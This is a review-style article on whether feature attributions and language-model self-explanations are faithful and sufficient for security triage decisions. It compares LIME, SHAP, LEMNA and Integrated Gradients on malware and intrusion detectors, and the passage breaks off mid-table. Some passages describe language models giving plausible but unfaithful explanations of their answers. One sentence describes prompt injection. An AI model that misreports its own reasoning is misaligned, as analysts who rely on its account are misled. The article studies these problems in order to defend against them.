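# Sufficiency of explanations for AI-assisted security decisions

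## What an explanation is asked to do in a security decision

Security teams use machine-learning models to flag malware, intrusions and software flaws, and many of these tools give a reason for each verdict. The reason may be a list of the features that raised a file's score, or a language model's written explanation of its answer. Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on what its reader has to decide, such as whether to block a file, isolate a machine or close a report. An explanation can convince the reader and still be wrong about the model, the attack or both.

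Much of this work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the unit that watches an organisation's networks and machines for attacks and responds to them. Its monitoring software raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Some alerts come from a detector, a model that labels a file, event or piece of code as malicious, vulnerable or benign. An analyst decides what to do about each alert. Deciding which alerts to close and which to investigate is called triage.

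Triage can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is harmless activity that the detector or the analyst treats as an attack, and a false negative, or missed attack, is an attack that either treats as harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that needless escalation uses up analysts' attention, while a closed alert may receive no further review, allowing a dismissed attack to continue.

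### One alert, from detector to action

In an invented example, a finance server sends 40 gigabytes of encrypted data at 02:10 to an internet address it has never contacted. A detector labels the transfer malicious, as probable data theft. The analyst sees this verdict next to a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input for its influence on the prediction. It lists the three features with the highest scores: the volume, the hour and the unfamiliar destination. A tool built on a language model might instead offer a self-explanation, the model's own written account of why it gave its answer. The analyst reads the explanation, perhaps looks up who owns the address and which program opened the connection, and then isolates the server, passes the case to a colleague or closes it.

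Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One SOC manager described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft when the model has no information about the backup schedule.

The analyst first wants to confirm or reject the verdict. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), several of the 21 SOC practitioners interviewed complained of commercial tools that raise an alarm with a one-sentence description and keep the logic behind it secret. Analysts then have to search raw network packets for what triggered the alarm, which encryption may make impossible. *PROVEX* (2025), a paper on explaining intrusion detectors, describes the same problem as a "trust gap", where a bare alert gives little indication of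 whether the attack is real. Many of the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues wanted a language model to give both reasoning and sources so that they could check its assessment against the facts.

An explanation also affects where the analyst looks next. *HESP* (2026), a paper on automated triage, gives the example of a sudden rise in failed logins and web errors. This looks like credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords in bulk, but it can also come from attackers probing a database, an authorised security scan, a misread health check, or an administration page that someone has exposed to the public network. A lookup of the busiest source address may return "malicious", but that result fits three of the five causes. Reading the administration page's settings takes little effort and confirms or rules out that cause, but an investigator will do it only with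 that possibility still in mind. An explanation that mentions only credential stuffing makes this check less likely.

An explanation may also have to justify the action to somebody else. A chief information security officer told Thurner and colleagues that customers whose files ransomware has encrypted "want accountability" and will not care about the technology. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, reports that courts do not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it links to the case. These purposes can call for different explanations. *Explainable Security* (Viganò and Magazzeni, 2018) cites the researcher Pieters's distinction between explanation-for-trust, which reveals how a system works inside, and explanation-for-confidence, which makes its user comfortable. An explanation can make the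 user comfortable without revealing how the system works.

Human analysts also have trouble explaining their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six real cases from their own SOC and asked for a verdict and a justification on each. Of the 72 decisions, 60 were correct, but only 22 of those came with a valid explanation of the actual cause. In one case, involving harmless developer traffic that a firewall rule permitted, eleven analysts reached the right verdict but only one could explain it. The analysts had about five minutes per case, which may account for part of the gap, and they all worked in the same SOC. Still, a correct verdict was weak evidence of a correct reason, and an analyst who cannot give a reason may well adopt the tool's explanation.

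### Plausibility, faithfulness and factual correctness

The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that researchers often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what made the model decide as it did. Jacovi and Goldberg took both definitions from earlier work and added the requirement that researchers state which property they are measuring. Security decisions also need factual correctness, which is whether the explanation names the true cause, such as the actual bug, regardless of what the model relied on.

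An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose that every theft in the detector's training data came from one part of the company network, and that the detector learned to score any large transfer from there as malicious. The location is an artefact, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with security. An explanation that lists volume, hour and destination would convince the analyst but misrepresent how the detector reached its decision. A faithful explanation would list the network location, which the analyst would rightly find odd.

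A faithful explanation can still be factually wrong. One practitioner told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. An explanation that cited those two words would accurately describe why the alarm went off but wrongly attribute the sale to an attack.

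An explanation can also be factually correct but unfaithful to how the model reached its decision. For example, a language model might label a function as vulnerable and point to a missing length check. The check really is missing, and a developer can fix it, but the model chose the label because of a code comment that reads "fix overflow later". The explanation helps the developer find the bug, but it is a poor guide to how the model would label the same bug without the comment.

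Jacovi and Goldberg warn that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Usefulness does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting would never reflect how the model decided.

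They also doubt that an explanation can be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Two meanings of "sufficient"

An explanation is sufficient for a decision when it gives the analyst good enough grounds to act without further checks. *HESP* uses this everyday sense when it describes an analyst judging when the evidence already suffices. Sufficiency depends on the action as well as the evidence, since closing an alert and shutting down a server require different grounds.

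Researchers who study explanation methods also use "sufficient" in a technical sense. A set *S* of features of an input *x* is sufficient if the detector *f* makes the same prediction for every input *x′* that agrees with *x* on *S*, so that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*). A looser version requires this only for nearly every such input. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a related test of faithfulness, which gives the model only the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures the effect on its prediction.

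A feature set can meet the technical definition of sufficiency and still give the analyst little help with the decision. Suppose volume, hour and destination form a sufficient feature set for the 02:10 alert. The detector then returns "malicious" whatever the other fields contain, including one that records a scheduled backup. But the analyst's decision depends on that backup. Conversely, a ticket in which an administrator requested the transfer may be all the analyst needs to close the alert, even though it contains no information about the model.

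### How a satisfying explanation misleads

Jacovi and Goldberg suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on the belief that it is faithful. Their example was a judge reading a model's forecast of reoffending. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) extends the argument to language models' self-explanations. Developers train these models on human writing and then reward answers that human raters find coherent. This training produces plausible explanations almost by default, but Agarwal and colleagues see nothing in it that guarantees faithful ones.

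They worry mainly about misplaced trust. They imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, while the prediction really depends on something like the weekday of the appointment. The explanation makes medical sense to the physician, who accepts the prediction without further scrutiny. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. The example is hypothetical, and experiments would have to show how often real readers behave like this physician. However, one practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues had noticed that language models can give sound reasoning even when their answer is wrong, which could lead to this kind of overreliance.

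In security the danger takes three forms, and the finance server can illustrate all of them.

An explanation can misstate the reason for a wrong decision. Suppose a thief is copying the finance records with a program they named after the company's backup software. A language model labels the transfer benign and explains that the size and hour fit a routine backup, but the label was actually based on the program's name. An analyst who knew that would have had grounds for doubt, because anyone can choose a name. Given only the size and hour, the analyst closes the alert.

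An explanation can also accurately describe how a model reached a wrong decision and make that decision look justified. For example, a detector may label a genuine backup to a new provider malicious because of the transfer's volume, hour and destination. The explanation correctly lists these features, which together suggest data theft, so the analyst cuts off the server in the middle of its backup. The explanation would pass a test of faithfulness, but the analyst needed information from outside the model to recognize that the backup was genuine.

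Finally, an explanation can hide the fact that a detector made the right decision for a bad reason. This time the theft is real and the verdict is "malicious", but the detector reacted to the server's place in the network, while the explanation lists volume, hour and destination. The analyst is right to isolate the server, but also comes away trusting the detector more. Months later, someone steals data from another part of the network, and the detector labels the transfer benign. Nadeem and colleagues warn that models like this, which rely on spurious correlations, can seem to perform well but fail to do so in practice.

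The analyst can look up a backup schedule, whereas the physician cannot check a forecast of epilepsy on the day it is made. An unfaithful explanation that names a checkable cause may therefore do little harm in a single case, as long as somebody checks that cause.

### Why security is a hard setting

The number of alerts makes checking them time-consuming. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed about 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Its SOC received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were linked to a successful attack. Roughly half were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. At least another 27% came from failed attacks. These figures come from one unusually open research network, and the proportions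 will differ at other SOCs.

When attacks are very rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50,000 alerts arrive in a day and five relate to real attacks. A model that catches all five and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will produce about 500 false positives, so only about one in a hundred of its "malicious" verdicts will be right. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit Axelsson with formalising this problem, the base-rate fallacy, and count it as still a main cause of alert fatigue. In such a queue, nearly every explanation of a "malicious" verdict explains a mistake, even if it faithfully describes how the model reached that verdict.

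Real attacks can also raise no alert, and explanations of alerts cannot help with those. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert data.

Wrongly isolating a critical server interrupts the business, but a missed attack usually does far more damage. For that reason, most of Thurner and colleagues' participants wanted language models to err towards false positives. The best-known example of a missed attack predates these models. In 2013, as Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a new detection tool at the American retailer Target picked up malware meant to steal customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

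Security decisions also involve an opponent who shapes the input. The thief in the invented case chose the program's name, and could also have chosen the hour and split the transfer into smaller pieces. Viganò and Magazzeni include attackers among those who can use explanations. Nadeem and colleagues describe how attackers can study a model's explanations to find its weaknesses, or tamper with the explanation method to change its output. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in the data a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Thurner and colleagues had left this attack off the list of risks they presented to practitioners, but many raised it or similar attacks unprompted, and one stressed that no reliable defence exists yet.

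## How feature explanations are computed, and why they disagree

The list next to the finance-server alert, with volume, hour and destination at the top, comes from a separate program that analyses the detector. Different programs often give different lists for the same input and detector. Black-box methods such as LIME, SHAP and LEMNA send inputs to the detector and record its outputs. White-box methods such as Integrated Gradients also use the detector's internal parameters.

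A toy detector makes the differences easy to calculate. It starts every transfer at a score of 0.1, then adds 0.2 if the hour is unusual and 0.6 if the volume is large or the destination is unfamiliar. It adds the 0.6 only once when both are true, so the 02:10 transfer scores 0.9. Any score above 0.5 counts as malicious.

### LIME: a linear model fitted around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. A detector's behaviour over all possible inputs may be far too complicated for a short list, but a simple formula may approximate it well close to a single input *x*. LIME looks for that formula in four steps:

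1. Make many altered copies of *x* by switching off random parts of it. In a text, this means deleting words.
2. Run the detector *f* on each copy *z* and record the score *f*(*z*).
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
4. Fit a linear model *g* with at most *K* features, choosing its coefficients to minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))². Here *z′* is a row of ones and zeros that records which parts of the copy are still switched on.

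The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that the feature pushed the score up.

The first hidden choice is which value replaces a feature when the tool turns it "off". Every transfer has an hour, so the tool cannot simply delete the hour as it could delete a word from a text, and must substitute another value. If it substitutes zero, the hour becomes midnight, which is also unusual, so the toy detector's score does not change and the hour appears irrelevant. If it substitutes an ordinary daytime hour, the score drops by 0.2.

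The width σ sets how much weight LIME gives to copies that are far from the original. Suppose that switching a feature off now means giving it an ordinary value. With a very small σ, only copies with a single feature switched off have much influence on the fit. Switching off only the volume leaves the score at 0.9, because the unfamiliar destination still adds the 0.6. Switching off only the destination also leaves it at 0.9, because the volume still adds the 0.6. LIME therefore gives 0.2 to the hour and nothing to the other two. With a very large σ, all combinations count equally, and volume and destination get 0.3 each, which puts them ahead of the hour even though the detector and the transfer are the same.

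The copies are also random, so a second run can produce a different fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful straight-line formula where the model bends sharply even close to the input. They pointed out that a tool can estimate the quality of the fit from its own samples and show that estimate to the user. Without it, an analyst who sees only three bars isn't warned when the fit is poor.

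### SHAP: credit averaged over combinations

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its rule for dividing credit from game theory, where Shapley values split a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the model's output as the payout. Let *v*(*S*) be the score that the detector would give on average if only the features in the set *S* were known, and let *M* be the number of features. The credit for feature *i* is

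φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature *i* joins the set. The first bracket weights these changes so that the result is an average over all the orders in which the features could join.

In the toy detector, whichever of volume and destination is added first raises the score by 0.6, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the possible orders gives each a credit of 0.3. The hour always raises the score by 0.2, so its credit is 0.2. The three credits sum to 0.8, the difference between the transfer's score of 0.9 and the starting score of 0.1.

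Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula gives an additive explanation with three properties. The credits must add up to the model's output (local accuracy), and an absent feature must get no credit (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other features, that feature's credit must not fall (consistency). LIME's usual settings can violate local accuracy and consistency.

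With 30 features there are about a billion possible sets, so Lundberg and Lee also offered a shortcut. Kernel SHAP switches features on and off, runs the detector and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but it uses different weights. A copy with *s* features switched on gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* features from *M*. With ten features, a copy with one feature on gets a weight of 0.1, the same as a copy with nine on, while a copy with five on gets about 0.0014. Kernel SHAP therefore gives copies that have almost nothing in common with the original as much weight as copies that closely resemble it, whereas LIME favours the close ones.

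SHAP's main hidden choice is the background, the collection of other inputs that supplies values for the unknown features. For a linear detector with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give each feature's credit as φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its distance from the background average. Suppose such a detector adds 0.01 to the score for every gigabyte. Against a background of office computers that send 2 gigabytes on average, the 40-gigabyte transfer gets +0.38 for volume. Against a background of backup servers that average 60 gigabytes, it gets −0.20. An analyst who sees the first value reads that the volume made the transfer look malicious, while one who sees the second reads that it made the transfer look harmless. Both values are correct, because each is measured against a different background.

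The usual shortcut also fills in each unknown feature as if it were independent of the known ones. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for Windows programs, because a file's structure links its headers, sections, imports and byte patterns. Mixing values from different files can therefore produce combinations that no real program could have, and the detector's scores for those combinations are used to compute the explanation. The study kept well-performing detectors fixed on three malware datasets, EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS, so that any change in the explanations could only come from settings such as the background.

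The name SHAP covers several algorithms, so an analyst who sees "SHAP" under a chart can't tell which one produced it. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) used DeepExplainer, a version for neural networks. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), a study of malicious circuits hidden in chips, used TreeExplainer, which takes advantage of the structure of decision trees. TreeExplainer explained 11,392 samples in about 13 seconds, compared with 278 for LIME.

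### LEMNA: several linear models and grouped features

*LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) argued that security data can break LIME's assumptions that a detector behaves almost linearly near the input and that features are independent of one another. In program code, for example, the meaning of a byte depends on the bytes around it.

LEMNA makes altered copies as LIME does, but fits a mixture of *K* linear models:

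y = Σ πₖ (βₖx + εₖ).

Each βₖ is one set of coefficients, πₖ is its share in the mixture, and εₖ is random error. LEMNA also uses the fused lasso, which limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features may differ by requiring Σ |βₖⱼ − βₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎| ≤ t. When *t* is small, neighbouring features have almost the same coefficient, so LEMNA picks out a run of bytes rather than a single byte. After the fit, LEMNA keeps only the linear model that best matches the detector near the input and ranks the features by that model's coefficients.

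Someone has to choose the limit *t* based on their judgement of the data. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for program code, where neighbouring bytes belong together, and to 10,000 for PDF files, where the features are relatively independent. They used 500 altered copies and six linear models for both, and reported that the results were not sensitive to these settings. The fitting procedure also starts from a guess at the coefficients and improves it step by step, so different starting guesses can lead to different results.

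### Integrated Gradients: a path from a baseline

A neural network's gradient measures how fast its output changes when one input changes slightly. The simplest white-box method uses the gradient as the explanation, but this fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1.

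Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline *b* that represents the absence of any signal. It moves in a straight line from *b* to the actual input *x* and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 small steps. The attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), so developers can use the total to check that they have taken enough steps. The calculation uses no random sampling, but it needs access to the network and does not suit decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

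The explanation depends on a hidden choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for photographs. For text, they used a row of zeros, which corresponds to no real text, and defended it on mathematical grounds. Malware has no obvious equivalent of a black image. A common choice is again a row of zeros, which in Android analysis represents an app that requests no permissions and calls no functions.

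All four methods also require a choice of how many features to display. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a white-box method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. For one Android malware sample, LRP gave 14 features more than a fifth of the maximum relevance, while LEMNA gave at least that much to 2,048 features. A display limited to ten features would make the two explanations look equally concise.

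### Six methods on four security systems

That example comes from Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, who compared LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP. They rebuilt four neural-network detectors from earlier research:

- Drebin+ looks for Android malware in features such as permissions and network addresses. Its dataset holds 129,013 apps.
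- Mimicus+ uses 135 features to recognise malicious PDF files.
- DAMD reads the raw instructions of Android apps, which can run to more than half a million per app.
- VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in short pieces of C and C++ source code.

For each input, one study took the ten highest-ranked features from two explanation methods (the top 50 for DAMD) and calculated the share that appeared in both. An overlap of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have no features in common. The methods differed considerably on all four systems, although the white-box methods resembled one another on some. On VulDeePecker, every method gave a different top ten.

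One of the code samples copies 100 characters into a buffer that holds 50. Integrated Gradients highlighted the call that fills the source string. LIME highlighted the call that does the copying, and marked the filling call as evidence *against* a vulnerability. A developer would probably prefer LIME's explanation, since the copying causes the overflow. That makes LIME's explanation more plausible, but its plausibility isn't evidence of what the network relied on.

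Warnecke and colleagues then ran each method three times on the same inputs and measured how much its top features overlapped between runs.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| LEMNA | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No black-box method reached 0.5 for consistency between runs on any system. If an analyst ran LIME twice on the same Android app, more than half of the top ten features would change on average. The white-box methods score 1.00 because they repeat a fixed calculation.

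Part of the instability probably comes from the settings. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered copies of each input, which is very few for an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions, and this may explain the figures near zero for DAMD. More copies would take longer, and LEMNA already needed about an hour for the largest DAMD sample. But even on Mimicus+, which has only 135 features, less than half of the top ten stayed the same. The measure can also exaggerate the instability. If 30 features have nearly equal influence, tiny changes in their scores can change which ones make the top ten. An analyst who sees only the top ten still gets a different explanation each time.

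Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP for security, and LIME when the model's internals are inaccessible, as they are to SOCs that buy closed commercial detectors. For that case, the study also tried training a substitute network on the detector's predictions and explaining the substitute with LRP. The top ten features overlapped with those from the original by about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for Mimicus+. These results were better than those of the black-box methods, but the explanation still describes a different model from the one that raised the alert.

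### Empty explanations for benign apps

Black-box methods rely on altered copies of the input that change the detector's verdict. If every copy gets the same label as the original, the linear model has no differences to fit and all the scores are zero. Warnecke and colleagues found that an explanation can be usable when as few as 5% of the copies fall in the opposite class.

Malicious apps usually pass this threshold. A few features, such as permission to send text messages, lead to the malicious verdict, and switching them off changes it to benign. In Drebin+, 97% of malicious apps passed. Switching off features of a benign app rarely changes the verdict to malicious, however, because deletion cannot add a suspicious feature. Only between a quarter and a third of Drebin+'s benign apps reached the 5% threshold (the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent), and fewer than 6% of DAMD's did.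 The problem was milder for PDF files, where 74% of benign samples passed, and for source code, where 91% did.

In one case, SHAP returned only zeros for a benign Android app, while plain gradients highlighted that the app uses a touchscreen, appears in the phone's launcher menu and has permission to use the internet. Almost any app has these features, malicious or not. A list of present features doesn't explain a benign verdict well, since the detector may have reached it by finding nothing suspicious.

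Integrated Gradients has a related weakness because its attributions add up to the difference between the detector's scores for the app and the baseline. If the detector gives the benign app nearly the same score as the all-zero baseline, the attributions must add up to almost zero. They may all be tiny, or large positive and negative values may cancel out. Either way, the program returns an explanation even though there is almost no difference in score to explain.

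Black-box explanations are therefore most likely to be missing for benign verdicts, the ones that lead an analyst to close an alert.

### Five methods on Android malware

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, studied Android malware independently of Warnecke's group. They used five malware collections of 1,260 to 9,133 samples each and 10,000 benign apps, with 295 features per app. Their main detectors were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They compared LIME, SHAP and LEMNA with two methods that produce rules instead of scores.

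The first, Anchor, searches for a short rule such that nearly all altered copies that satisfy it get the same label as the original. This is close to the looser definition of a sufficient feature set. The second, LORE, generates similar inputs with a genetic algorithm, trains a small decision tree on them and reads a rule off the tree.

Fan and colleagues measured agreement between two methods as twice the number of features their lists shared, divided by the lists' combined length. Average agreement among the five methods stayed below 0.3 on every dataset, whether the lists held one feature or 20. For one malicious app, the rules from Anchor and LORE shared no features. LIME and LEMNA both counted the permission to read text messages as evidence that the app was malicious, and LEMNA ranked it first. SHAP also ranked it first, but as evidence that the app was *not* malicious.

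Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because of how agreement is measured. LORE's rules contain only three or four features on average, and a three-feature rule and a 20-feature list can score at most 6/23, or 0.26, even if the list includes the whole rule. But agreement was still below 0.3 with five-feature lists, for which the maximum is 0.75.

To test stability, Fan and colleagues trained forests of 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, which performed almost identically, and explained each forest's predictions for the same apps. LIME and SHAP had stability scores around 0.85, Anchor and LORE stayed below 0.6, and LEMNA averaged under 0.4. For one app from the GoldDream malware family, LORE's rule for the 99-tree forest required that the app not call the function for sending text messages, while its rule for the 100-tree forest required that the app call it. At least one of these rules therefore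 does not describe the app.

Nearly the same ten features topped each forest's overall ranking, so Fan and colleagues attributed the instability to the explanation methods. Two forests with similar overall rankings could still treat a single app differently. However, Fan and colleagues also report that LORE gives considerably different results in separate runs on one unchanged model, which differences between forests cannot explain.

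LIME and SHAP look far more stable in Fan's test than in Warnecke's, even though Fan's test changes the model as well as repeating the explanation. The type of detector may be one reason. All of Warnecke's detectors were neural networks, and when Fan and colleagues repeated their test on other models, LIME and SHAP were much more stable on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, than on neural networks. A stability figure from one detector is therefore a poor guide to stability on another. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. In a master's thesis, *Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection*, Yu (2024) found LIME best on a consistency measure, at 70%, and SHAP best on a soundness measure, at 97%.

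### What disagreement and stability can show

If two methods give one feature opposite signs, they cannot both be complete accounts of the decision, but neither is necessarily wrong, because they may measure different things. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it alone limits the output along the path from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

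Correct rules can differ even more, and may share no features. For the toy detector, a large volume guarantees a score of at least 0.7, so "volume is large" is a sufficient feature set for the malicious verdict. "Destination is unfamiliar" is another. One tool could report the first and another the second. An analyst who saw only the volume rule might confirm that the volume was normal for a backup and dismiss the alert, without learning that the destination alone would have triggered it.

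Related features cause a similar problem. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* describes a test that added exact duplicates of features to the data. SHAP credit moved from the original features to their copies, even though the researchers confirmed that the detector performed as well as before. Real malware data contains many near-duplicates, such as several measurements of the same section of a file, so two explanations may name different features and mean much the same thing.

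When LIME gives two different feature lists for the same input, detector and settings, the difference is sampling error, because both runs measure the same thing. Neither list deserves much weight until the lists agree when more samples are used.

A stable explanation method can still be uninformative. A program that always listed the first ten features in alphabetical order would score 1.00 for stability and explain nothing. Plain gradients are also perfectly stable, but in the levelled-off example they always return zero for the one input that matters.

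*Extending XReason* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME with a formal method that calculates minimal feature sets responsible for a prediction, using CICIDS-2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic. SHAP gave identical results on two runs, while LIME's scores and rankings changed every time. Despite this difference in stability, both overlapped little with the formal method. SHAP scored 0.39 and LIME 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. The paper concludes that its formal method is more correct. The low overlap may arise partly because a minimal feature set is not the same thing as an average contribution. The formal method also sorts features into only two ranks, which no full ranking can match exactly.

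Explanation methods sometimes agree. In the study of malicious circuits, LIME and SHAP ranked the same three features highest for both classifiers tested. But only five features ever took first place in LIME's rankings, which left little room for disagreement. The rankings also summarise the whole test set and could hide disagreement about individual circuits.

Explanations can agree because of the method that produced them. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), which did not use security data, compared models that perform about equally well but may work differently. SHAP named different top features for two models in 10–12% of cases, while LIME almost never did. On wine-quality data, LIME gave essentially the same top feature for all 27 models, from two families. The paper attributes this to LIME's tendency to pick one dominant feature for every model, and warns that LIME's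 perfect score on one of the paper's tests reflects a lack of disagreement rather than a successful check.

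## Tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input or the detector and checking whether the result fits the explanation. They do this because nobody has a record of the detector's true reasons to compare an explanation with, and comparing explanation methods with one another cannot show which of them describes the detector correctly.

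A hypothetical detector for malicious PDF files illustrates what such tests can catch. It gives a file a score of 0.95 if the file contains JavaScript, which attackers often use to run code, or if its creation date has a certain time zone, and 0.05 otherwise. The time zone is an artefact, because the attackers behind the training files happened to work in that time zone. One file has both features and scores 0.95, but the explanation names only JavaScript.

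That explanation is true, because JavaScript alone guarantees the score, and an analyst will find it satisfying. But it omits the time zone, which would have produced the same score without any JavaScript.

### Deleting the top features

The simplest test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and runs the detector again. Warnecke and colleagues call the score that remains the descriptive accuracy:

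DAₖ(x, f) = f(x | x₁ = 0, …, xₖ = 0)_c

Here x₁ to xₖ are the *k* top-ranked features and *c* is the class the detector originally predicted. If the detector relied on those features, its score for *c* should fall quickly as *k* grows. Despite the name, a lower value means a better explanation.

The study plotted the average score against the number of deleted features and measured the area under each curve. A small area means the score fell steeply as features were deleted.

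| System | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradients | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

On Drebin+, the score was 0.891 after deleting SHAP's top features and 0.446 after deleting those of Integrated Gradients. On DAMD, only Integrated Gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal made much difference. LIME did about as well as these two methods only on source code. SHAP's results are probably due in part to its instability between runs. The figures are therefore evidence against SHAP as the study ran it on these networks, but weaker evidence about Shapley values in general.

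A steep fall in the score is good evidence that the deleted features mattered, at least as a group. A flat curve is harder to interpret. Deleting JavaScript from the PDF leaves the score at 0.95 because the time zone remains. A tester might conclude that JavaScript had no influence, although it is enough for the verdict on its own. Deleting both features lowers the score to 0.05. If the explanation ranks JavaScript first, the page count second and the time zone third, the score stays flat for two deletions and drops sharply at the third, which makes the time zone look like the only feature that matters.

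Setting a feature to zero also does nothing if the feature is already zero. Many malware features record whether an app has a permission or calls a function, and a detector may rely on the absence of one. For one malicious app in the study by Fan and colleagues, the rule from the Anchor method had seven conditions, and five of them were that the app did not call a particular function. Such conditions add nothing to an explanation's score on a deletion test, even if they are right.

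### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, paired deletion with its opposite. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. For a model *m*, an input *x* and a predicted class *j*, let *r* be the words that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

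Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for its answer when the selected words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when the model receives only those words, so a low value is good. If an explanation scores every word instead of selecting some, DeYoung and colleagues calculate each measure for the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

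Finding that a set of features has a good sufficiency score is much weaker than finding that the set is sufficient. A sufficient set preserves the prediction whatever the rest of the input contains, while the score tests only the case where the rest is missing.

For the PDF file, different explanations would get these scores:

| Features named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0 | 0 |
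| Time zone | 0 | 0 |
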